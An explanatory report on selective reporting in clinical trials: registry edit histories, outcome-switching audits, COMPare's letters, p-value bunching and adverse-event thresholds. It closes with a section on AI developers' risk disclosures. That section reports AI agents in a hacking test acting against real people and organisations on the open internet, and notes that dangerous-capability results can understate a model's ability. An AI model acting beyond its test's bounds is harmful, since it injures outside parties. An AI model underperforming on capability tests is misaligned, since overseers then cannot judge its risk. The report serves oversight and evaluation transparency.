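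## Audits of changed outcomes and posted p-values

A sponsor can replace the registered primary outcome before filing results and then publish an article that matches the new entry. Comparing the posted record with the article will not reveal the switch, so researchers have examined the dated history of each record and looked for signs of selective reporting in the p-values that sponsors post.

### Reading the history of a record

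Readers can open the dated old versions of a record in a few clicks, although ClinicalTrials.gov does not display them prominently, according to Decker and Ottaviani (2023) in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*. An outsider finds the day the first participant enrolled, opens the last version filed before it, and compares the outcomes there with those in the latest version. In the invented blood pressure trial, the switch from the three-month to the six-week result might leave this history:

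| Version filed | Stage of the trial | Registered primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | Before the first participant enrols | Mean change in systolic pressure at three months |
| 4 March 2025 | Researchers are still taking readings | Mean change in systolic pressure at three months |
| 20 November 2025 | Two months after the last reading | Mean change in systolic pressure at six weeks |
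| 15 September 2026 | Sponsor files results | Mean change in systolic pressure at six weeks |

The third version, like a late analysis plan, is suspicious but may be harmless if the trial was still blinded, so that the researchers did not know who was taking the drug. The site does not record the reason for a change.

Auditors also can't use the history to detect a choice that the first entry left open. If the sponsor had registered only "blood pressure" and added the rest in November 2025, an auditor might class that edit as a clarification.

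### How often registered outcomes change

For *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2014), Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues downloaded the record of every trial of a treatment or other intervention that was on the site in October 2012. Of the 89,204 trials with a registered primary outcome, 28,229 (32%) had changed it. This count includes trivial rewording, so they read the entries for two diseases. They found real changes in 50 of 422 multiple sclerosis trials (12%) and 248 of 2,836 diabetes trials (9%). One trial had replaced a disability score with the yearly rate of relapses.

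The odds of a change after the primary completion date were 1.8 times as high for industry-funded trials as for trials without industry funding. Ramagopalan and colleagues suggest this may be because companies update their records more diligently. Some changes in older records may also have occurred because the form had no field for the primary outcome until late 2004 and left it optional until December 2012.

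The follow-up *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,238 completed trials with posted results. Trials that changed the primary outcome after completion had 1.5 times the odds of reporting a significant primary result. This is weak evidence of switching, because more than 92% of the trials had such a change, leaving fewer than 1,000 without one for comparison, and the researchers did not check whether the changed outcome was the significant one.

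*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, a 2023 study of German university medical centres, reports that 393 of 1,746 trials (23%) changed the primary outcome in the registry after the trial began. In 142 trials (8%), the change was major, meaning that the researchers added, dropped or re-ranked a primary outcome. Roughly one trial in ten is therefore a better estimate of how often serious changes occur within the registry than one in three.

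The newest audits cover secondary outcomes too. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, published in July 2026, compared the first and latest versions of 150 records. Of the 1,032 outcomes first registered, 203 (20%) were missing from the latest versions. Those versions listed 1,260 outcomes, of which 431 (34%) were new. Only about a tenth of the 1,260 matched the original exactly. Many of the edits added detail, such as the type of variable, but sponsors also often redefined the time point.

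*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials registered between January 2017 and December 2024. It rated the change to a primary outcome as high-impact in 26 trials. The sample is small and the most common type of change was clarification, but sponsors clearly kept editing outcomes after the 2016 rule took effect.

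### From the first registration to the article

The number of changes these audits find can depend heavily on which version of the registration they use. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, published in July 2025, followed 122 trials. The primary outcome changed between the first and last registration in 87 (71%), but between the last registration and the article in only 9 (7%), so comparing the articles with the current records would have missed most of the changes.

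The German study shows the same problem. In a sample of 292 trials, the article differed from the latest registry entry in 120. In another 41, the article matched the latest entry, but the researchers had changed that entry during or after the trial. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that the primary outcome differed in only 8 of 45 trials, but it compared the articles with the final registration.

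In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) compared the primary outcomes of 559 trials, drawn from a random sample of articles published from 2011 to 2015, with their original registry entries. Four trials were not registered, 92 were registered only after completion, and 74 had no clear primary outcome registered. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. Altogether, 300 of the 559 trials (54%) had either changed a primary outcome or had no usable original entry to compare against.

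A 2024 study of stomach, bowel and liver trials, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%), after excluding 27 with entries too imprecise to check. The types of change were quite different:

| Main change between registration and article | Chen and colleagues | *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* |
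|---|---|---|
| Registered primary outcome missing or unlabelled | 66 | 21 |
| New primary outcome | 40 | 4 |
| Different time point | 17 | 32 |
| Primary outcome demoted to secondary | 6 | 6 |
| Secondary outcome promoted to primary | 1 | 13 |

Chen and colleagues also tested whether trials with changed outcomes reported larger treatment effects. They converted the results to odds ratios, where a value below 1 means the treatment group did better. The odds ratio in trials with a changed outcome was on average 0.84 times that in the other trials, which they describe as a 16% larger effect. For example, an odds ratio of 0.80 would become about 0.67. When they left out trials with more than two groups, however, the multiplier was 0.96 and compatible with no difference. The exaggeration may therefore come mainly from trials with several comparisons to choose from.

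Authors seldom explain why their published outcomes differ from the registered ones. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that 124 of 466 articles did not match the registered primary outcomes at all, and that only four articles gave specific reasons for discrepancies. The figure of 124 probably overstates switching, because one registration can lead to as many as 14 articles, and later ones may legitimately cover other questions. Explanations were more common in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023), which found that authors justified 8 of 19 changes to the registered outcome.

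### COMPare's letters to five journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at Oxford checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and tried to correct the articles as they appeared. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if they could not find one, its last registry version, using only versions from before the trial began. If the authors had declared a change in the article, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

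The articles correctly reported 74 of 97 primary outcomes (76%) and 55% of 818 secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. The team found at least one discrepancy in 58 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each. The rate is so high because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. By a narrower measure, 13 trials (19%) had a primary outcome that was missing from the article.

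| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 online |

Editors at the *New England Journal* cited a lack of space and said they had never required authors to comply with the CONSORT guidelines. They added that readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the articles had room for an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each, and that checking a trial took one to seven hours. *JAMA*'s editors said that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. *The Lancet*'s editors left the trials' authors to reply.

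The *Annals* editors wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", because early plans can be wrong. They also called registry entries vague and outdated, and said they relied mainly on protocols. They were right that many entries are vague, but none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. Their point about faulty plans doesn't answer the letters, because the team accepted any change the authors had declared.

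In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, and told journalists that it had planned this before the dispute. Lewis's *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* reports that the policy also covers changes to the protocols. The *BMJ* formally corrected one article.

The *New England Journal* gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the team's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. The team rejected all six and said that in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The team was not an independent judge of its own work, but it published its coding sheets for others to check. It acknowledged two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

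### What the trialists replied

Twenty groups of researchers responded to the 23 published letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies in a companion paper, also called *COMPare*. Eight groups acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Three said, mistakenly in the team's view, that they should have updated the registration. The updated registration would have matched the article, so only someone who opened the registration's history would have seen the discrepancy.

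The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, gave the best defence. They said they had fixed their outcomes and analysis plan before unblinding the data. If so, they could not have chosen outcomes according to which arm did better. The auditors' stricter standard, that researchers must declare any change after the trial starts, is still easier for outsiders to check, because the start date is in the record but outsiders usually have to trust the researchers about who had seen the data.

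Another group objected that the team had inflated the number of discrepancies by counting each time point as a separate outcome. The group had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years without registering those time points, and the team counted 21 undeclared outcomes. The objection is a fair warning about totals, but HHS also counts each time point as a separate outcome.

Other replies were less convincing. One group said word limits had prevented it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, yet its article included 16 outcomes it had not registered. In another case, *Annals* had stated that a trial's protocol was available on request. When the team asked for the protocol, the company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and the journal corrected the statement.

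### Fewer successes in large heart trials

If registration prevents researchers from choosing a favourable outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should find a benefit once registration becomes normal. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

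None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that earlier researchers could measure many things and present the most successful one as the primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose their primary outcome, they could have reported a success in up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost the same share as before 2000.

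Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the decline in the success rate. A shift from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison seemed unlikely to explain it, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry involvement was common in the later trials and should, if anything, have raised the success rate. A shortage of promising drugs also seemed unlikely, because nearly all the trials tested previously studied treatments. They could not rule out better routine care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become more closely involved in designing trials. They warn that they cannot show from their study that registration caused the decline.

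Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, and the registry didn't open until February 2000. Researchers could have registered those trials' outcome measures before publication, but not before the trials began.

The primary outcomes also changed. In 10 of the 17 earlier successes, the primary outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is usually easier to improve than the rate of death or heart attack. Only four of the later trials used such a measurement. This shift can't explain the whole decline, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, about half of the earlier ones succeeded, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

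With only 25 later trials, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a broader 2024 study, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials (28%). The fall to 8%, though large, is poor evidence of how much registration achieves by itself.

### Looking for bunched p-values

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for selective reporting without comparing any outcomes. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the best p-value. In honest results, p-values just below the conventional 5% threshold for significance should be about as common as p-values just above it. The test works as follows:

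1. The researchers collected 12,621 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,977 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.
2. They converted each p-value into a z-score, which measures how far a result lies from no effect, in standard errors. The formula is z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and 0.01 becomes 2.58.
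3. They drew a curve of how common each z-score was and looked for a spike just above 1.96. A spike would suggest that sponsors had nudged near misses over the threshold.
4. They estimated the height of the curve at 1.96 from the scores below it and again from the scores above it. If the second height is significantly greater, some non-significant results may be missing.
5. They compared the share of significant results in phase 2 and phase 3, where companies have more at stake.

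The posted results showed no spike just past the 5% significance threshold, although earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals. The distribution did jump at the threshold, a z-score of 1.96, for phase 3 trials by companies outside the ten largest, the only statistically significant break. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for a drug's approval, showed no such break.

Innocent errors can look like manipulation in this test. Colgate-Palmolive entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, probably meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues excluded the company's trials because they would have created a large false spike.

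The share of significant results rose from 46% in phase 2 to 71% in phase 3 in industry trials, but stayed at about 35% in other trials. Companies have a good reason to drop drugs that do badly in phase 2, so the researchers linked phase 2 trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how a phase 2 result affected the chance of continuing, then gave more weight to the phase 2 results most likely to lead to phase 3.

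For the ten largest companies, this explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise, and the remainder could be due to chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 of 25.8 points remained unexplained. The calculation assumes that similar phase 2 and phase 3 trials would have the same expected z-score. But phase 3 trials are usually larger, and doubling the number of participants multiplies the expected z-score by about 1.4 if the effect stays the same. Larger trials may therefore account for some of the unexplained rise.

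A smooth curve of z-scores does not rule out outcome switching. If a sponsor switches from an outcome with a p-value of 0.40 to one with a p-value of 0.003, the z-score moves from 0.84 to 2.97, leaving no trace near the significance threshold of 1.96. The analysis also omits sponsors who post no p-value.

### Registration before the trial starts

Decker and Ottaviani applied the same test to newer data and split the trials by when they registered. In the 1,206 trials registered after the start date, the curve was 54% higher just above 1.96 than just below it. They found no significant break in the 3,604 trials registered on or before that date. Both groups posted their results through the same site, so filling in the results form was not enough to prevent the suspicious pattern.

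Trials that registered on time were also more likely to be blinded and to have an independent committee monitoring the data. To allow for such differences, the researchers looked at results with z-scores within 0.2 of the significance threshold (p-values from about 0.03 to 0.08). In this range, 63% of results from late-registered trials were significant, 9 points more than for trials registered on time. The gap was about 12 points when they compared trials by the same sponsor and adjusted for other features, though this estimate was less certain. When they halved the range, the same-sponsor comparisons no longer showed a clear difference.

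The test also covers only the 9.5% of eligible trials that had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome. It measures only when a sponsor first registered a trial, so a trial that was registered on time but switched its outcome a year later would be grouped with those that kept theirs.

In the COVID-19 trials, edit histories revealed changes in 71% of the primary outcomes. Readers who saw only the final records would have had little reason to suspect any. Together, the studies support requiring a specific registry entry dated before the trial starts and a public record of every later change, rather than a results form alone. They don't show how much a public edit history deters outcome switching.

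## What different thresholds leave out

Nobody can register every harm in advance, so whoever writes up a trial has to decide afterwards which adverse events to list, often with a rule such as "events in at least 5% of participants". *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* (Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues, 2019) tested how much the choice of rule matters.

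Researchers collected the available accounts of 28 placebo-controlled trials, 21 of gabapentin for nerve pain and 7 of quetiapine for bipolar depression. For six of the gabapentin trials and two of the quetiapine trials, they had the manufacturer's clinical study report. These eight reports appeared to list every adverse event, which no public journal article, posted record or FDA review did for any of the trials. The researchers could therefore use the reports to see which events a given reporting rule would remove.

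### The three parts of a selection rule

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues broke the rules they found into three parts:

- a numerical threshold, which was 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% or 10%
- the group it applied to, which was any one arm, the drug arm, or all participants combined
- a required difference between groups, which was none, more common on the drug than on placebo, or at least twice as common

The invented blood pressure trial, with 200 people in each arm, shows how much each part can change. Headache affected 11 people on the drug and 8 on placebo. The corresponding counts were 10 and 4 for cough, 9 and 3 for dizziness, 7 and 1 for vertigo, and 6 and 1 for light-headedness.

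| Rule | Events listed |
|---|---|
| More than 5% in any arm (the least the 2016 rule allows) | Headache |
| At least 5% in any arm | Headache, cough |
| At least 5% of all participants | None |
| At least 5% on the drug and twice the placebo rate | Cough |
| At least 3% on the drug and twice the placebo rate | Cough, dizziness, vertigo, light-headedness |

Applying the threshold to all participants combined can easily leave out a side effect. In a trial with two arms of equal size, an event that occurs only on the drug has to affect 10% of the drug arm to reach 5% overall.

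Requiring a difference between groups can help. The last rule in the table leaves out only headache, which was nearly as common on placebo. But the same requirement can exclude a large effect if the event is also common on placebo. Suppose 30 people on the drug have nausea, against 16 on placebo. The drug seems to have caused nausea in 14 more people, yet a rule that requires twice the placebo rate would leave it out, because 30 is less than twice 16.

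### From 316 kinds of event to five

Five thresholds, three groups and three differences make 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 possible rules. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues applied all 45 to the events in each of the eight company reports. The report on one quetiapine trial, run by AstraZeneca, described 316 kinds of adverse event:

| Rule | Kinds of event listed |
|---|---|
| None | 316 |
| At least 1% in any group | 126 (40%) |
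| At least 2% in any group | 67 (21%) |
| At least 10% on quetiapine and twice the placebo rate | 5 (2%) |

Every public account of this trial that stated its rule used the last one.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had set a rule in advance for any of the trials. The company reports included the protocols but did not specify how later publications would select events. Authors could therefore have tried several rules and kept the one that made the drug look best. The study doesn't show that any of them did so, and a company may have routinely followed a rule without writing it into a protocol.

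Many sources with adverse event results didn't state a rule for which events to list. Fifteen of the 47 on gabapentin and 19 of the 22 on quetiapine did. Seven trials had several sources that stated their rules, and for two of these trials the sources listed different events. For another trial, a public source left out events it should have included under its own rule.

The drop from 316 to 5 is in kinds of event, not in patients affected. In the quetiapine trial, 190 of the 316 kinds affected fewer than 1% of people in every group, which in an arm of 200 would be one person at most. Five common side effects that each affected 40 people in such an arm would account for 200 cases, more than 190 rare ones that each affected one person. The company reports may also have listed near-synonyms as separate kinds of event, since the same researchers had found in earlier work that trialists did not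 group events for reporting.

The evidence comes from only two drugs and from company reports on 8 of the 28 trials. The quetiapine trial dates from before Congress required results tables. The study also covers only events that researchers recorded without a checklist or regular tests. It is good evidence that the choice of rule can matter a great deal, but not good evidence of how much a typical article omits today.

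### The one choice that the 2016 rule leaves

HHS settles two of the three parts for posted records: the threshold applies to any single arm, and the sponsor can't require a difference between groups. HHS also caps the number at 5%. Only 4 of the 45 rules would meet these conditions, those that report events occurring in at least 1%, 2%, 3% or 5% of any group. A sponsor could not lawfully use the rule that reduced the quetiapine trial to five kinds of event in a posted record today.

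Sponsors can therefore choose their threshold. Choosing a lower one, even after seeing the data, can only add events to the table, and it adds them whether or not they favour the drug. In the invented trial, a sponsor that set a threshold of 4% to show cough would have to show dizziness too. This is a strong protection against sponsors choosing events one by one.

A 5% threshold is a much weaker protection against omission. In the quetiapine trial, between 5 and 67 kinds of adverse event affected more than 5% of at least one group. The five most common kinds did, and there can't be more than 67 because any kind above 5% would also pass the 2% rule, which only 67 did. A sponsor could therefore lawfully leave out at least 249 of the 316 kinds, apart from any serious ones.

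### What sponsors choose

The best direct evidence on sponsors' thresholds is the hay fever study, *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. It compared the records and articles of 45 trials, about three quarters of them sponsored by industry. The median threshold was 5% in the records but 0% in the articles. Because 5% is the legal maximum, at least half of the records must have used it.

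The article and the record had different thresholds in 26 of the 45 trials, and the article's was lower in 24 of these. These 24 articles were also more likely to report more non-serious events than the record did. The sponsors of these trials evidently had data on rarer events and were willing to publish them, so they probably didn't choose the record's 5% threshold to conceal those events. They may simply have treated the maximum as the default.

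The study does not explain how it coded articles that stated no threshold, so the median of 0% may be less reliable. Such articles can be common. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that 40 of 45 articles stated no threshold. Of the other five, two gave the same threshold as the record, two gave a higher one and one gave a lower one.

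A wider but older count also shows that few sponsors volunteered a complete list of adverse events. In a sample of 202 trials, Riveros and colleagues found that 26 posted records (13%) and 10 articles (5%) listed all adverse events in each arm. Of the other 176 records, 174 gave only the most common events.

A count of the thresholds in all posted records would show whether 5% is the norm outside these samples. Anyone could make one from the AACT database, but nobody seems to have published one.

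No law limits the threshold in articles on cancer drugs, and some set it high. *Cardiovascular Eligibility Criteria and Adverse Event Reporting* (2024) examined trials that combined two types of cancer drug, immune checkpoint inhibitors and VEGF inhibitors. Fifteen of these trials used a threshold, which in the main article was 10% for six trials and between 20% and 25% for five. At 20%, authors could leave out a problem that affected 79 of 400 patients. Nine trials had lower thresholds for more severe events, though some of those thresholds were still as high as 10%.

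### Readability, burden and noise

There are good reasons not to print 316 rows in a journal article. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, who oppose thresholds, accept that a list of hundreds of events could overwhelm doctors and patients. Many of the events have nothing to do with the drug, and a long, confusing table can hide an important harm while appearing transparent. Most people deciding on treatment want a summary they can trust.

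Long lists also produce false alarms. If a reader compared quetiapine with placebo on all 316 kinds of event, chance alone could yield up to 16 statistically significant differences on average.

These arguments are better reasons to organise the list than to delete most of it. A website, unlike a printed article, can show common events first and leave the rest for readers who want them. A frequency threshold also doesn't remove noise well, since in the invented trial it keeps headache and drops vertigo.

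HHS also defended the threshold by arguing that it limits sponsors' work. This argument is fairly weak for drug companies, since the manufacturers of gabapentin and quetiapine had already listed every event in their reports. It is stronger for a university that has never compiled such a report, especially if its staff would have to standardise hundreds of descriptions by hand.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues suggest that researchers could agree on a core set of harms for each drug or group of drugs, and ask every participant about them in the same way. This would put the harms that matter most to patients in the summary, even if they were not the most common. It would not help with harms that nobody anticipated, so readers would still need the full list.

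### How rare harms vanish from pooled results

Rare harms often become visible only in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Suppose sponsors run ten trials of the blood pressure drug, each with 200 people per arm, and in each trial 4 people on the drug and 1 on placebo lose some hair. No single trial gives good evidence of a side effect, but together they show 40 cases among 2,000 people on the drug and 10 among 2,000 on placebo, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. All ten records would list hair loss with a threshold of 1%, but none would with a threshold of 5%, so no one could add up the cases.

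Doctors often rely on reports made after a drug is on the market to find such harms. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that those reports lack the comparison group a trial has.

When some trials list an event and others don't, the pooled figure can be wrong in either direction. *Meta-analysis of Censored Adverse Events* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in data from 125 trials of cancer immunotherapy with 20,218 patients. More than half of the data on treatment-related adverse events were missing, in many cases because the event fell below a reporting cut-off such as 3% or 5%.

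They simulated the effect with ten trials of 100 patients for each of three drugs, removed the lowest results, and pooled the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| True frequency | Nothing missing | Lowest 40% missing | Lowest 80% missing | Lowest 80% missing, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

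With 80% of results missing, the estimate for the rarest event was typically more than double the true figure. The first row matters little for posted records, because if an event truly affects 20% of people, a trial of 100 would almost never find it in 5% or fewer. But if the true frequency is 1%, a 5% threshold would remove nearly every result, a greater loss than any in the simulation.

The correction in the last column treats an unlisted event as partial information. If a trial has n participants and the largest count it may leave out is c, an unlisted event affected between 0 and c people. If the event's true frequency is θ, the probability of a count in that range is the sum of C(n,k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) for k from 0 to c, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. In an arm of 200 with a 5% threshold, c is 10. The probability that the event goes unlisted is almost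 100% if its true frequency is 1%, about 58% if it is 5%, and 7% if it is 8%. The model combines these probabilities with the counts from trials that did list the event.

*Shiny-MAGEC* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a free web application for the method and describes two common mistakes that it avoids. Counting unlisted events as zero makes the drug look safer than it is, while dropping the trials that don't list the event makes it look more dangerous. A sponsor that leaves out rare events may therefore be making its own drug look worse. In the paper's example, on severe lung inflammation in patients taking the cancer drug atezolizumab, dropping those trials gave an estimate of 0.51%, against 0.38% with the correction. The two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error. Many of these cases would also probably count as serious, and a posted record has to include serious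 events whatever its threshold.

The correction also requires each trial's threshold, which most of the transfusion articles did not report. Even with the threshold, an analyst can't recover an event that no trial listed, because nobody would know to look for it.

People who review the evidence sometimes add their own rules for selecting which harms to include. *Harms in Systematic Reviews Paper 2* (2021) examined 70 reviews of gabapentin and found that 13 had applied such a rule, in some cases one as vague as "the most common harms". Another 31 did not report whether they had. A side effect may therefore have to pass two thresholds before it reaches a doctor who reads only the review.

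### CONSORT's advice against thresholds

The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals endorse, have moved further from the 5% rule over time. Under the main 2010 checklist, authors were to report "all important harms" but could decide which harms were important. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), the guidelines' updated extension on harms, calls thresholds such as 5% arbitrary and notes that authors often choose them after the fact. It strongly recommends against using any threshold, and says that authors who use one anyway should fix it in advance and state it. The main article can summarise the harms, with the full list in supplementary files.

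The extension also rejects selecting harms by clinical importance, because that relies on the authors' judgement. How much a minor harm matters depends on who is taking the treatment. A healthy person having a screening test has little to gain, so even a small harm may outweigh the benefit, while a cancer patient may accept the same harm for a better chance of survival. Mayo-Wilson helped write the extension, so its position is not independent of the 2019 study, though the group that wrote it also surveyed more than 200 people, including patients, editors and industry staff.

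The main CONSORT checklist followed in 2025. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) dropped the word "important" and now ask for all harms in each group to be reported. They "strongly discourage" thresholds and cite a reanalysis of individual patient data from six gabapentin trials that found important harms missing from the published reports.

The 2004 version of the CONSORT harms extension also discouraged thresholds, but such advice has had limited effect so far. Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that reporting of the extension's items ranged from 9% to 69% and improved only slightly after the extension was published. The legal cap of 5% is far less demanding than CONSORT, but it is binding. A sponsor can satisfy both by entering 0 as the threshold in the posted record.

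## What AI developers' public risk summaries report

AI developers publish their safety test results mainly in system cards, which accompany new models, and risk reports, which cover a company's models over several months. Both can contain dangerous-capability summaries. California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information, but let them choose which numbers to report.

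### Summaries without tables

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank. Developers that make less than $500 million file a less stringent report, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

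HHS chose tables over prose for trial results, whereas California's law lists subjects to cover but no fields to fill in. A developer might therefore satisfy the duty to summarise its results by writing only that it tested the model and found the risk low.

Late changes to the bill also removed risk assessments of models used only internally from the public report. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those summaries from public records requests, according to CalMatters. According to the Assembly's analysis, other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

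Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI, or they may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. The code's transparency chapter offers a fixed form, the Model Documentation Form, which the Commission describes as an easy way to record the information that the act requires of every provider. But the form doesn't cover dangerous-capability tests. AGORA's copy of the chapter, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, leaves the extra documentation for the riskiest models to the code's safety chapter.

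Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, developers send a full model report to the EU's AI Office. They publish a shortened version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It must describe the results in general terms and may omit sensitive commercial information. Neither the code nor California's SB 53 requires a public table of test results.

### A hacking test reported like a trial

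The best recent example of detailed reporting comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). AISI had planted a weak point for the model to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

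AISI's results for two OpenAI models fit easily into a participant flow table. The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the reason for the unfinished run comes from *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Row | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 12 | 12 |
| Runs completed | 11 | 12 |
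| Runs stopped by an unrelated infrastructure problem | 1 | 0 |
| Runs in which the model broke in | 11 | 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

AISI describes the models as succeeding in every completed run. Readers need the first two rows to tell how many runs were not completed. Counting GPT-6 Astra's one missing run as a failure lowers its success rate only from 100% to 92%.

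The counts also let readers work out the uncertainty, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone, since 100% could mean two successes in two runs or 200 in 200. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, 12 successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 74% to 100%. For 11 out of 12, the interval is about 62% to nearly 100%.

AISI also disclosed two facts that weaken its finding because they made the task easier. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. The counts alone don't show how many runs would have succeeded with the intended access, but readers who know about the error can treat the result with more caution.

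For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, and it warns in the abstract that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. Between 10 and 13 November, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can keep adjusting a model until launch, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

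A third model, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. This suggests that the range was hard, which makes the other two results more informative. If the older model had the same extra access, its failures also suggest that the setup error alone did not make the network easy to enter.

The headline on Constantin's article is based on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Constantin gives both sets of figures, but a summary with room for only one set could report the fastest run and make the model look much cheaper to misuse.

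AISI has also reported harm as a share of test runs. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing on a hacking challenge acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records this in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That figure combines several models, which hides their separate rates, just as combining two doses in one column of a trial's results table hides the results for each dose. One model could have caused all ten incidents, in which case its rate would be higher than 8%.

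### When failure is the welcome result

A developer that wants to release a model has reason to hope that a dangerous-capability test will find nothing, unlike a drug company, which usually hopes that its trial will find an effect. This makes elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, especially important. Suppose a model solves 3 of 20 hacking tasks with a plain prompt, and 11 of 20 with better tools and several attempts at each. A developer could truthfully report 15% or 55%. The lower figure would understate the model's ability, much as an adverse event table can miss harms if nobody asked the trial's participants how they felt.

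Developers also have a reason to report high scores, since a model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who fix them. This makes the direction of any bias harder to predict than in a drug trial, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried, whether the score is high or low.

### OpenAI's thresholds and percentages

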